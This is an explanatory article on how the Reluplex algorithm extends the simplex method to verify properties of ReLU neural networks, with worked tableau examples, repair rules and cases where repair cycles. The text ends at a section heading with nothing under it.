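# How Reluplex repairs violated ReLU constraints inside the simplex method

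## Verifying a ReLU network with constraints and the simplex method

Reluplex is an algorithm that checks whether a trained neural network satisfies a given property, for example that a certain output stays below a limit for every input in some range. It either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Reluplex* (2017) and tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The name is short for "ReLU with Simplex". Reluplex extends the simplex method, which solves systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLU, the only non-linear function in these networks.

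Testing cannot prove that a network behaves correctly across a range of real-valued inputs. The range contains infinitely many points, and a network that behaves correctly on every tested point can still fail on a slightly different one. A proof has to cover the whole range at once, so Reluplex uses constraints on the network's values instead of listing the inputs.

### From a network to a query

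A feed-forward network computes its outputs layer by layer. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through an activation function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x). A ReLU is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs 0. If Vᵢ is the column of values in layer i, Wᵢ the matrix of weights leading into that layer and Bᵢ its biases, then

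```
Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)
```

where the ReLU acts on each entry separately. Katz and colleagues state this formula for every layer after the input, the last one included. Their own worked example leaves the output as a plain weighted sum, which is also the usual design.

A property requires the outputs to meet a condition for every input in a given region. A verifier tries to prove it by searching for a counterexample. Suppose an output y should stay below 10 whenever the input lies between 0 and 1. The query combines the constraints describing the network, the input range, and the negated condition y ≥ 10. If some assignment of values satisfies all of these, the answer is SAT and the assignment contains an input that violates the property. If none does, the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

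The negation of "at most 10" is "strictly more than 10", but the basic version of simplex handles only ≤, ≥ and =. Extensions for strict inequalities exist, but Katz and colleagues leave them out for simplicity. Albarghouthi (2021) also omits them in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, whose examples recur below, on the ground that most properties of networks do not need them. Some properties can also fail in more than one way, and each way needs its own query. "Output A has the lowest score" fails if any other output scores lower, so with five outputs there are four queries to refute.

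Everything in such a query is linear except the ReLUs. The encoding isolates them by giving each neuron two variables, called a ReLU pair. The backward-facing variable xᵇ is the neuron's value before the ReLU, and it appears in the equation that connects the neuron to the previous layer. The forward-facing variable xᶠ is the value after the ReLU, and it appears in the equations of the next layer.

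Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one input, two hidden neurons and one output, with all biases at zero. Call the input x₁, the hidden neurons 2 and 3, and the output x₄. The linear equations are

```
x₂ᵇ = x₁
x₃ᵇ = −x₁
x₄  = x₂ᶠ + x₃ᶠ
```

and the ReLU constraints are x₂ᶠ = max(0, x₂ᵇ) and x₃ᶠ = max(0, x₃ᵇ). One of the hidden neurons passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign flipped, so the output is the absolute value of the input. (The 2017 paper describes the output as always identical to the input, which is true only for inputs of zero or more. The slip does no harm, because the query in the example keeps the input in that range.) The query asks whether x₁ can lie in [0, 1] while x₄ lies in [0.5, 1]. Clearly it can, for instance at x₁ = 0.5.

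Without the two ReLU constraints, only the linear part of the query remains. It consists of equations and bounds, including the bound xᶠ ≥ 0 that every ReLU output obeys. The linear part is much weaker than the full query because none of its equations ties x₂ᵇ to x₂ᶠ. For example, the assignment x₁ = 0, x₂ᶠ = 0.5, x₄ = 0.5, with all other variables set to zero, satisfies every linear constraint, but no run of the network could produce it. If the linear part has no solution, the full query has none either, since adding constraints cannot create solutions. But a solution of the linear part is a counterexample only if it also satisfies the ReLU constraints.

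### Simplex without an objective

George Dantzig developed the simplex method in 1947 to find the best solution to a linear problem, such as the cheapest plan that meets a set of requirements. Textbooks usually divide the method into two phases. Phase one finds a point that meets the constraints, and phase two moves from there towards the optimum of an objective function. Verification needs only phase one, because any input that violates the property will do.

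The method needs its constraints in a particular form. Albarghouthi's running example has three inequalities in two unknowns:

```
  x + y ≥  0
−2x + y ≥  2
−10x + y ≥ −5
```

Each left-hand side gets a new variable of its own, and the constant on the right becomes a bound on that variable:

```
s₁ =    x + y      s₁ ≥  0
s₂ =  −2x + y      s₂ ≥  2
s₃ = −10x + y      s₃ ≥ −5
```

The three equations on the left are the tableau. The variables that the tableau computes, initially s₁, s₂ and s₃, are basic. The others, initially x and y, are non-basic, and the algorithm can set them directly. Every variable xᵢ has a lower bound l(xᵢ) and an upper bound u(xᵢ), either of which may be infinite. The assignment α gives each variable its current value α(xᵢ). These values are all 0 at the start, so the equations hold even if some values violate their bounds.

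Each equation in the original problem gets a new variable whose lower and upper bounds are equal. In the small network, x₂ᵇ = x₁ becomes a₁ = −x₁ + x₂ᵇ, with both bounds of a₁ set to 0. The other two equations get a₂ and a₃ in the same way, so there are nine variables, three of them basic.

Two operations change the state. Write Tᵢⱼ for the coefficient of the non-basic variable xⱼ in the row of the basic variable xᵢ. An update adds some amount δ to a non-basic variable and recomputes every basic one:

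```
α′(xⱼ) = α(xⱼ) + δ
α′(xᵢ) = α(xᵢ) + δ · Tᵢⱼ      for every basic xᵢ
```

A pivot exchanges the roles of a basic variable xᵢ and a non-basic variable xⱼ whose coefficient in that row is not zero. It solves the row xᵢ = Σ cₖxₖ for xⱼ,

```
xⱼ = xᵢ/cⱼ − Σ (cₖ/cⱼ) xₖ      summing over the non-basic k other than j
```

and substitutes the right-hand side for xⱼ in all the other rows. (Albarghouthi prints the general formula with its signs reversed, but his worked pivots use the correct one.) A pivot leaves all the values as they were. Its purpose is to make a variable adjustable that was not adjustable before.

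Not every exchange helps. If a basic variable is too small, its partner in the pivot must be one that can still move in the direction that raises it. Katz and colleagues collect the suitable partners in two sets. The set slack⁺(xᵢ) holds the non-basic variables that can move so as to increase xᵢ, and slack⁻(xᵢ) those that can move so as to decrease it:

```
slack⁺(xᵢ): every non-basic xⱼ with  Tᵢⱼ > 0 and α(xⱼ) < u(xⱼ),
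                                or   Tᵢⱼ < 0 and α(xⱼ) > l(xⱼ)

slack⁻(xᵢ): every non-basic xⱼ with  Tᵢⱼ < 0 and α(xⱼ) < u(xⱼ),
                                or   Tᵢⱼ > 0 and α(xⱼ) > l(xⱼ)
```

The whole method then fits into five rules.

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot₁ | a basic xᵢ is below its lower bound, and xⱼ is in slack⁺(xᵢ) | pivot xᵢ with xⱼ |
| Pivot₂ | a basic xᵢ is above its upper bound, and xⱼ is in slack⁻(xᵢ) | pivot xᵢ with xⱼ |
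| Update | a non-basic xⱼ is outside its bounds | add a δ that brings xⱼ within them |
| Failure | a basic xᵢ is too small and slack⁺(xᵢ) is empty, or too large and slack⁻(xᵢ) is empty | answer UNSAT |
| Success | every variable is within its bounds | answer SAT |

The current assignment satisfies the equations throughout a run, but it may violate the bounds, and a step that fixes one violation often causes another. Pivots only scale and combine rows, so the tableau always has the same solutions as at the start. Updates recompute the basic variables, so the assignment always solves the tableau's equations. Albarghouthi's version is a little stricter and also keeps all non-basic variables within their bounds. This is easy in his examples, where only the new variables have bounds. In a network query, the inputs and outputs have bounds too. In the small network, for example, x₄ is non-basic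 and starts at 0, below its lower bound of 0.5, so the Update rule is first used to move it.

Simplex works with assignments that violate some constraints and corrects the violations one at a time. Reluplex extends this tolerance to ReLU constraints, which may also be violated for a while and which a later step can repair.

### Two problems by hand

Take the three inequalities again. With every variable at 0, s₁ and s₃ are within their bounds, but s₂ is 0 and should be at least 2. Its row is s₂ = −2x + y. Since x and y have no bounds, either could move to raise s₂, and the choice falls on x because it comes first in the order x, y, s₁, s₂, s₃. The pivot gives

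```
x  =  0.5y − 0.5s₂
s₁ =  1.5y − 0.5s₂
s₃ =   −4y +   5s₂
```

Now s₂ is non-basic, and an update with δ = 2 puts it on its bound. The basic variables change as a result, with x and s₁ both falling to −1 and s₃ rising to 10.

That step repaired s₂ and broke s₁, which must not be negative. In the row of s₁ the variable s₂ has a negative coefficient, so it would have to decrease, and it is already at its lower bound. It offers no slack. The variable y does, with a coefficient of 1.5 and no upper bound. Pivoting s₁ with y gives

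```
y  =  (2/3)s₁ +  (1/3)s₂
x  =  (1/3)s₁ −  (1/3)s₂
s₃ = −(8/3)s₁ + (11/3)s₂
```

and an update with δ = 1 raises s₁ to 0.

| | x | y | s₁ (≥ 0) | s₂ (≥ 2) | s₃ (≥ −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| after the first pivot and update | −1 | 0 | **−1** | 2 | 10 |
| after the second pivot and update | −2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | 22/3 |

The values in bold violate a bound. No value in the last row does, so the Success rule applies. (The textbook gives the final s₃ as 7/3, which is a misprint because −10 · (−2/3) + 2/3 = 22/3.) In the xy-plane, the assignment moves from the origin to (−1, 0) and then to the corner where the lines x + y = 0 and −2x + y = 2 meet.

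A second example from Albarghouthi has no solution:

```
s₁ =  x +  y      s₁ ≥ 0
s₂ = −x − 2y      s₂ ≥ 2
s₃ = −x +  y      s₃ ≥ 1
```

From the all-zero start, s₂ is too small, and pivoting it with x and raising it to 2 sends s₁ down to −2. Pivoting s₁ with y and raising it to 0 then leaves s₃ with the row

```
s₃ = −3s₁ − 2s₂
```

and the value −4, when it should be at least 1. Both coefficients are negative, so s₃ can rise only if s₁ or s₂ falls, and both are already at their lower bounds. The set slack⁺(s₃) is empty and the answer is UNSAT.

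If xᵢ is below its lower bound and slack⁺(xᵢ) is empty, the problem is infeasible. Every non-basic variable with a positive coefficient in xᵢ's row is then at or above its upper bound, and every one with a negative coefficient is at or below its lower bound. No assignment within the bounds can therefore give xᵢ a larger value than its current one, which is too small. Since the row follows from the original equations, the original problem has no solution either. In the example, this can be confirmed without simplex. The definitions of the three variables make 3s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ equal to zero for every x and y, but the bounds require it to be at least 0 + 4 + 1 = 5.

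### What Bland's rule prevents

The five rules leave choices open, since several basic variables may be out of bounds at once and several non-basic ones may offer slack. Any SAT or UNSAT answer is correct whichever choices the solver makes, but bad choices can make it cycle through the same states forever. Bland's rule prevents this by fixing an order of the variables. The solver always takes the first basic variable in that order that is out of bounds and pivots it with the first non-basic variable that offers slack. It then never returns to an earlier division into basic and non-basic variables, and since there are only finitely many divisions, it must stop.

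It is not obvious that phase one alone needs such protection. The classic examples of cycling start from a feasible point and go round in circles because of the objective function, which the version for verification lacks. Felgenhauer and Middeldorp (2017), in *Constructing Cycles in the Simplex Method for DPLL(T)*, ran into the question while teaching a course and answered it with a computer search. They fixed a sequence of pivots, generated tableaux at random, and asked a solver to find bounds and starting values under which that sequence would repeat. An average run took about 2,000 attempts and less than 15 seconds. One of the cycles needs only four variables:

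```
x₃ =  x₁ + 2x₂      −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0      −5 ≤ x₃ ≤ −4
x₄ = 2x₁ +  x₂      −4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0      −7 ≤ x₄ ≤ 1
```

This problem has solutions, for example x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2, but a cycle of eight allowed pivots leads from the all-zero assignment back to itself. The first pivot exchanges x₃ with x₁ and leaves both x₁ and x₄ out of bounds. Under Bland's rule, x₁ would be selected next and one more pivot would solve the problem, but in the cycle x₄ is selected instead. Felgenhauer and Middeldorp also show that the rule must restrict the choice of both basic and non-basic variables. Under a different variable order, the same cycle follows the rule for basic variables and violates it only in the choice of a non-basic one.

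The choice of pivots greatly affects speed, so solvers do not always follow Bland's rule. Nearly all the leading SMT solvers (programs that decide logical formulas involving arithmetic and other theories) use this form of simplex for linear arithmetic. According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, many of them choose pivots by local heuristics that can cycle, watch for signs of this, and gradually move towards a rule that guarantees termination, such as Bland's.

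### Why a ReLU does not fit

Simplex cannot decide the whole query on its own because no set of linear constraints on xᵇ and xᶠ describes a ReLU. The pairs (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy xᶠ = max(0, xᵇ), but their midpoint, (0, 0.5), does not. If two points satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, their midpoint does too, so any linear constraints that allow the two correct pairs also allow the incorrect one.

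But each half of the function is linear. An active ReLU means xᵇ ≥ 0 and xᶠ = xᵇ, and an inactive one means xᵇ ≤ 0 and xᶠ = 0. The obvious remedy is to split every ReLU into these two cases and run simplex on one combination at a time. The small network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations. With x₁ in [0, 1] and x₄ in [0.5, 1], they give the following results.

| Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | What the linear problem implies | Answer |
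|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ = 0, so x₄ = 0 | UNSAT |
| active | inactive | x₄ = x₁ | SAT, for x₁ from 0.5 to 1 |
| inactive | active | x₄ = −x₁, and the input range leaves only x₁ = 0 | UNSAT |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ = 0, so x₄ = 0 | UNSAT |

A network with n ReLUs gives up to 2ⁿ linear problems. The search can return SAT as soon as it finds one with a solution, but it must rule out all of them to return UNSAT, which proves the property. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

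Simplex takes exponential time in the worst case but is fast in most uses. With the either-or encoding, however, Katz and colleagues report that the exponential growth does occur in practice and limits the approach to very small networks. They found much the same when they encoded the networks as mixed-integer problems, in which variables restricted to 0 or 1 select the cases. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

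Part of the difficulty comes from the problem itself. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method, including Reluplex, is fast on every query. But the either-or encoding may also do unnecessary work, because it commits every ReLU to one of its two cases before simplex has determined whether that ReLU prevents a solution.

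## How Reluplex repairs a violated ReLU

Reluplex keeps the ReLU constraints out of the tableau and runs simplex on the linear part alone. Once every variable is within its bounds, it checks the ReLU pairs. If the two values in a pair violate the ReLU constraint, Reluplex changes one of them, and simplex then fixes any bound violations this causes. The repair uses only simplex's existing update and pivot operations.

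### What must hold and what may fail

The state of a simplex run consists of the set B of basic variables, the tableau T, the bounds l and u, and the assignment α. Katz and colleagues add a set R that lists the ReLU pairs, so a Reluplex state is

```
⟨B, T, l, u, α, R⟩
```

For the small network with two hidden neurons, R contains ⟨x₂ᵇ, x₂ᶠ⟩ and ⟨x₃ᵇ, x₃ᶠ⟩. Each pair lists the value before the ReLU first; Albarghouthi uses the reverse order. R stays the same throughout a run.

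As in simplex, the tableau equations hold at every step, but vari

bounds may be violated temporarily. Reluplex also allows temporary violations of the ReLU constraints. It treats xᶠ ≥ 0 as an ordinary bound, so even a ReLU's output can be negative for a few steps.

In a plain feed-forward network, the equations never link the two values of a pair. In the small network, the equations of the hidden neurons contain only x₁, x₂ᵇ, x₃ᵇ, a₁ and a₂, and the equation of the output contains only x₂ᶠ, x₃ᶠ, x₄ and a₃. These two groups have no variable in common, so no pivot can mix them, because a pivot only combines rows that share a variable. Simplex can therefore set the output to any permitted value without changing the input. A repair copies a value from one side of a ReLU to the other, and so from one group of equations to the other.

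### The repair rules

Reluplex takes over the simplex rules Pivot₁, Pivot₂, Update and Failure. It replaces Success with a stricter rule and adds three rules for repair.

| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | xᵇ is non-basic, α(xᶠ) ≠ max(0, α(xᵇ)), and α(xᶠ) ≥ 0 | add α(xᶠ) − α(xᵇ) to xᵇ |
| Update_f | xᶠ is non-basic, and α(xᶠ) ≠ max(0, α(xᵇ)) | add max(0, α(xᵇ)) − α(xᶠ) to xᶠ |
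| PivotForRelu | xᵢ is basic and belongs to a ReLU pair, xⱼ is non-basic, and Tᵢⱼ ≠ 0 | pivot xᵢ with xⱼ |
| ReluSuccess | every variable is within its bounds, and α(xᶠ) = max(0, α(xᵇ)) for every pair | answer SAT |

One more rule splits a ReLU into its two cases and serves as the fallback when repair does not succeed.

Update_b gives xᵇ the current value of xᶠ. Update_f applies the ReLU to xᵇ and gives xᶠ the result. Here is what the two rules do to some inconsistent pairs, as long as neither variable depends on the other:

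| xᵇ | xᶠ | after Update_b | after Update_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | 2 | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| 3 | 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| 3 | −1 | not allowed | (3, 3) |

In the first row, Update_b makes the ReLU active and Update_f makes it inactive. Later steps can reverse either repair. A case split also chooses between the active and inactive cases, but it adds constraints that hold for the rest of that subproblem. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes repair as a soft correction, in contrast to the hard constraints of a split.

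The last row shows why Update_b requires xᶠ to be non-negative. Copying −1 onto xᵇ would give the pair (−1, −1), which is still inconsistent because max(0, −1) is 0. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the solver has to change xᶠ instead. If the solver restores all bounds before it repairs any ReLU, xᶠ is never negative at that point, so the condition matters only when the solver applies the rules in another order.

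Each update can change only a non-basic variable, because the tableau computes the values of the basic ones. If xᵇ and xᶠ are both basic, neither update applies until PivotForRelu makes one of them non-basic by swapping it with a non-basic variable from its row. The solver can also use PivotForRelu when only one of them is basic, to choose which one to change. For example, if xᵇ is non-basic and xᶠ is basic, the solver can pivot xᶠ out of the basis and update xᶠ instead of xᵇ.

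The conditions do not prevent an update from violating other constraints. Update_b can push xᵇ past its upper bound, and it changes every basic variable whose row contains xᵇ. Some of those variables may then leave their bounds or break ReLU pairs that were consistent before the update.

### Bounds first, then one ReLU

The rules determine which steps are allowed, and the solver has to choose among them. Katz and colleagues fix all out-of-bounds variables first and only then turn to a violated ReLU. If the repair breaks any bounds, they restore those before the next repair. Albarghouthi writes this order out as an algorithm, which in outline is:

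```
repeat
    run simplex from the current assignment
    if simplex answers UNSAT, answer UNSAT
    if every ReLU pair is consistent, answer SAT
    choose one inconsistent pair and repair it
    if this pair has needed too many repairs, split it
```

After a repair, simplex must continue from the current assignment, because restarting from zero would discard the repair. It may still change the repaired variable to restore a bound, even if that undoes the repair, because it works only on the linear constraints.

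Solving the linear part first can save work. If simplex finds it unsolvable, the solver can stop without checking any ReLUs. Otherwise, the solver only has to repair the pairs that simplex leaves inconsistent. Wu and colleagues describe this as treating the ReLUs lazily, in the hope that many are irrelevant to the property.

### A run that ends in SAT

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on the small network, with the input x₁ (v₁₁ in their notation) in [0, 1] and the output x₄ (v₃₁) in [0.5, 1]. The journal version corrects the 2017 paper's description of this network to state that the network returns its input only when the input is non-negative. Katz's lecture slides, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs* (2018), go through the same run and list the values after every update.

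The initial tableau is

```
a₁ = −x₁ + x₂ᵇ
a₂ =  x₁ + x₃ᵇ
a₃ =  x₄ − x₂ᶠ − x₃ᶠ
```

All values are 0, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ must stay at 0 for the network's equations to hold. Only x₄ is out of bounds, because it must be at least 0.5. It is non-basic, so an update can raise it to 0.5 directly. This also raises a₃ to 0.5.

Now a₃ is too large. In its row, x₂ᶠ and x₃ᶠ have negative coefficients and no upper bounds, so raising either of them would bring a₃ down. Lowering x₄ would too, but x₄ is already at its lower bound. Katz and colleagues choose x₂ᶠ, and the pivot gives

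```
a₁  = −x₁ + x₂ᵇ
a₂  =  x₁ + x₃ᵇ
x₂ᶠ =  x₄ − x₃ᶠ − a₃
```

An update returns a₃ to 0 and raises x₂ᶠ to 0.5. Every variable is now within its bounds, so simplex has solved the linear part. But x₂ᵇ = 0 and x₂ᶠ = 0.5 violate neuron 2's ReLU constraint, which requires x₂ᶠ = max(0, x₂ᵇ) = 0.

This is the only repair of the run. Since x₂ᵇ is non-basic and x₂ᶠ is not negative, Update_b applies and raises x₂ᵇ to 0.5. Both ReLU pairs are then consistent. But the row of a₁ contains x₂ᵇ, so a₁ also rises to 0.5, which is outside its bounds. a₁ is the difference between the hidden neuron's input, now 0.5, and x₁, which is still 0.

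Simplex takes over again and pivots a₁ with x₁:

```
x₁  = x₂ᵇ − a₁
a₂  = x₂ᵇ + x₃ᵇ − a₁
x₂ᶠ = x₄ − x₃ᶠ − a₃
```

The pivot has replaced x₁ in the row of a₂. An update returns a₁ to 0, which raises x₁ to 0.5 and a₂ to 0.5. One variable is still out of bounds, and simplex pivots a₂ with x₃ᵇ:

```
x₁  =  x₂ᵇ − a₁
x₃ᵇ = −x₂ᵇ + a₁ + a₂
x₂ᶠ =  x₄ − x₃ᶠ − a₃
```

The last update returns a₂ to 0 and lowers x₃ᵇ to −0.5. Neuron 3 stays consistent, because a ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input and x₃ᶠ is 0.

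This table gives the values after each update. Bold marks a variable outside its bounds and italics mark an inconsistent ReLU pair.

| | bounds | start | x₄ raised | a₃ returned to 0 | x₂ᵇ repaired | a₁ returned to 0 | a₂ returned to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ᵇ | none | 0 | 0 | *0* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ᶠ | at least 0 | 0 | 0 | *0.5* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
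| x₃ᵇ | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x₃ᶠ | at least 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0.5 to 1 | **0** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 |
| a₃ | fixed at 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReluSuccess applies to the last column and the answer is SAT. The counterexample is the input 0.5, for which the network outputs 0.5. The run needed three pivots, five updates (one of which was the repair) and no case splits. Simplex first set the output side to 0.5, the repair copied that value backwards across the ReLU, and simplex then changed the input to match.

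In this example, the input range alone implies that x₂ᵇ lies in [0, 1] and x₃ᵇ in [−1, 0], so a solver that tightened bounds at the start could determine which case applies to each ReLU without any repair. Katz and colleagues leave bound tightening out of the example and solve it with repairs instead.

### What the choices can cost

The rules allowed other choices at several steps of this run. For example, a₁ was too large after the repair, and its row was a₁ = −x₁ + x₂ᵇ. Pivot₂ allows simplex to lower a₁ either by raising x₁ or by lowering x₂ᵇ, which has no lower bound. If simplex picks x₂ᵇ, the update returns it to 0 and undoes the repair.

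The same danger returns one step later, when a₂ is too large and either x₂ᵇ or x₃ᵇ can bring it down. Katz and colleagues pick x₃ᵇ. Bland's rule, with the variables in the order of the table's rows, would pick x₂ᵇ, because it comes first. The pivot and the update then produce

```
x₁  = −x₃ᵇ + a₂
x₂ᵇ = −x₃ᵇ + a₁ + a₂
x₂ᶠ =  x₄ − x₃ᶠ − a₃
```

with x₁ and x₂ᵇ back at 0 and x₂ᶠ still at 0.5. All bounds hold, and neuron 2 is inconsistent again, with exactly the values it had before the repair. This time both of its variables are basic, so the solver needs PivotForRelu. The row of x₂ᵇ offers three partners:

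- If x₂ᵇ changes places with x₃ᵇ, the tableau becomes the final one of the run above. Update_b raises x₂ᵇ to 0.5, x₁ follows to 0.5 and x₃ᵇ to −0.5, and the solver answers SAT at once.
- If x₂ᵇ changes places with a₂, the repair pushes a₂ up to 0.5. This is the very state in which Bland's rule chose x₂ᵇ, and a solver that makes the same choices again will go round in circles.
- If x₂ᵇ changes places with a₁, the repair pushes a₁ to 0.5, and simplex has to restore that bound first.

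Bland's rule guarantees only that a single uninterrupted run of simplex will not cycle. A repair changes the values between runs, so the rule does not prevent Reluplex from cycling. This is one reason Reluplex limits the number of repairs.

The solver also has to decide which variable of a pair to change. Wu and colleagues call the strategy for this decision the direction heuristic, and they point out that both directions are often possible. In the run above, the solver could have changed x₂ᶠ instead of x₂ᵇ when neuron 2 had the values (0, 0.5). Since x₂ᶠ was basic, this would have taken a pivot first, for example with x₃ᶠ:

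```
x₃ᶠ = x₄ − x₂ᶠ − a₃
```

Update_f then lowers x₂ᶠ to 0, and x₃ᶠ rises to 0.5 so that the output stays the same. All bounds hold and neuron 2 is now consistent, but neuron 3 now violates its ReLU constraint, with values (0, 0.5).

Moving the violation from neuron 2 to neuron 3 makes it harder to repair. If the solver raises x₃ᵇ to 0.5, then a₂ = x₁ + x₃ᵇ also becomes 0.5. Because x₁ is already at its lower bound of 0, simplex can lower a₂ only by lowering x₃ᵇ, which undoes the repair. Neuron 3 is active only when the network's input is negative, and the query allows no negative inputs, so the neuron cannot produce 0.5. The solver can fix the violation only by lowering x₃ᶠ, which means neuron 2 must produce the 0.5 again.

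Wu and colleagues base their own direction heuristic on what they call the polarity of a ReLU. If xᵇ ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the polarity is

```
(l + u) / (u − l)
```

A ReLU's polarity is close to 1 if its input range is mostly positive and close to −1 if the range is mostly negative. For example, a range from −1 to 9 has a polarity of 0.8. Wu and colleagues present the polarity heuristic as a way to speed up satisfiable queries, in which the solver must find a counterexample.

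The solver also chooses which inconsistent pair to repair first and in which order to restore the bounds. When a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the solver chooses which value within the bounds to give it. In the run above, it could have set x₄ to 0.8 instead of 0.5, and it would then have found the input 0.8.

### A repair that achieves nothing

So far every repair has at least made its own pair consistent, even if simplex undid it afterwards. That can fail too. Suppose xᵇ is non-basic, xᶠ is basic, and the row of xᶠ is

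```
xᶠ = xᵇ + s
```

where s stands for the other terms of the row. If xᵇ = 0 and s = 0.5, then xᶠ = 0.5 and the pair is inconsistent. Update_b adds 0.5 to xᵇ. But xᶠ depends on xᵇ and rises by 0.5 as well, so the pair becomes (0.5, 1). Another repair gives (1, 1.5). Both variables move together and the gap stays at s. With s = 0.5, the pair would be consistent at (−0.5, 0), but Update_b moves xᵇ in the opposite direction.

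The general case follows from the update formula. Let c be the coefficient of xᵇ in the row of xᶠ, and g the gap α(xᶠ) − α(xᵇ). Update_b adds g to xᵇ and therefore c · g to xᶠ, so

```
new gap = (α(xᶠ) + c · g) − (α(xᵇ) + g) = c · g
```

If c is 0, one repair closes the gap, and if c is 1, the gap never changes. Each repair halves the gap when c is ½, so it never reaches zero, and doubles it when c is 2. When c is −1, the two values can swap. With the row xᶠ = −xᵇ + 1, for example, repeated repairs move the pair from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and back.

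In the initial tableau of a plain feed-forward network, c is always 0 because xᵇ and xᶠ belong to groups of equations with no common variable. Pivots don't change this, so c can become nonzero only if something joins the groups, such as an earlier case split or a property that compares an output with an input. When Albarghouthi's version splits a ReLU, the active case adds the equation xᶠ = xᵇ for that neuron, which joins the two groups.

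The small network shows this. Suppose the solver has split on neuron 3 and is working on the active case. There is now a fourth equation, a₄ = x₃ᶠ − x₃ᵇ, with a₄ fixed at 0, and x₃ᵇ may not be negative. Combining the four equations gives

```
x₂ᶠ = x₂ᵇ + x₄ − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ − a₄
```

All the a's are 0 when the bounds hold, so this is the harmful row with s = x₄. Simplex finds the values x₄ = 0.5, x₂ᶠ = 0.5 and 0 for every other variable. If the solver tries to repair neuron 2 with Update_b while this row is in the tableau, the pair (x₂ᵇ, x₂ᶠ) goes from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 1). The update also moves x₃ᵇ to −0.5, which this case forbids. Simplex can correct that only by lowering x₂ᵇ to 0 again, which returns the solver to where it started.

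Albarghouthi prevents this with extra conditions on the pivot. His algorithm makes both variables of the pair non-basic before it changes either of them, and it never uses one as the pivot partner of the other. Updating one non-basic variable does not change the others, so the repair always makes that pair consistent. He notes in a footnote that the 2017 paper does not state these conditions and that omitting them may waste iterations. A suitable partner always exists, because every row contains at least one of the variables that stand for the original equations, such as a₁.

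In the example, the solver could pivot x₂ᶠ with x₄:

```
x₄ = x₂ᶠ − x₂ᵇ + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄
```

Update_b now gives neuron 2 the values (0.5, 0.5), and x₄ falls to 0 instead. That is below its lower bound, so simplex must continue, but it cannot succeed in this subproblem because no solution exists with neuron 3 active. The conditions guarantee only that a repair takes effect, and simplex can still undo it. They also require extra pivots, although Update_b would work without them in a plain feed-forward query.

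### Repair finds counterexamples but proves nothing

If a property holds, no sequence of repairs can establish that by itself. Repairs change the values and sometimes the form of the tableau, but they leave the bounds and the solutions of the equations as they are. So once simplex has found a solution of the linear part, that part remains solvable however many repairs follow. For the loop to end in UNSAT, something must first narrow the bounds or add an equation, and that takes bound tightening or a case split. (A repair can contribute indirectly, because Katz and colleagues tighten the bounds of a variable whenever a pivot makes it basic.)

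Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, accordingly treat repair as a heuristic search for a counterexample. They illustrate Reluplex with another network that has two hidden neurons. With the inputs p and q, both in [−2, 2], and the hidden neurons g and h, its equations are

```
gᵇ =  p + q
hᵇ = −p − q
y  = −gᶠ − hᶠ
```

The property is that y stays above −5, so the query asks for y ≤ −5. No such input exists, because y equals −|p + q| and cannot fall below −4. Bunel and colleagues show the first steps of a run:

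| | p | q | gᵇ | gᶠ | hᵇ | hᶠ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| linear constraints restored | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −5 |
| h repaired | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 |
| linear constraints restored | −2 | −2 | −4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | −5 |

In the third row, hᵇ is 4 although −p − q is 0, so the repair has broken a linear constraint. In Katz and colleagues' tableau, this would appear as an auxiliary variable outside its bounds of 0. Simplex restores the equation by moving both inputs to −2. Neuron h is then consistent, but the values of g, (−4, 1), are further apart than before.

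Neither way of repairing g leads to a solution. Lowering gᶠ to 0 raises y to −4, and simplex must then raise gᶠ or hᶠ again to lower y to −5. Raising gᵇ to 1 instead requires p + q = 1, which makes hᵇ equal to −1 and violates the ReLU constraint between hᵇ and hᶠ. The linear part stays solvable, so simplex never returns UNSAT, and without a case split or tighter bounds the repairs would go on forever.

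## When repair fails and a ReLU is split

The small network with two hidden neurons outputs the absolute value of its input. If x₁ lies between −1 and 1, the output x₄ cannot exceed 1, so a query that requires x₄ to be between 1.5 and 2 has no solution. Repair cannot prove this, and Reluplex soon reaches a state from which it can repair the two neurons in turn forever.

### A run that goes in circles

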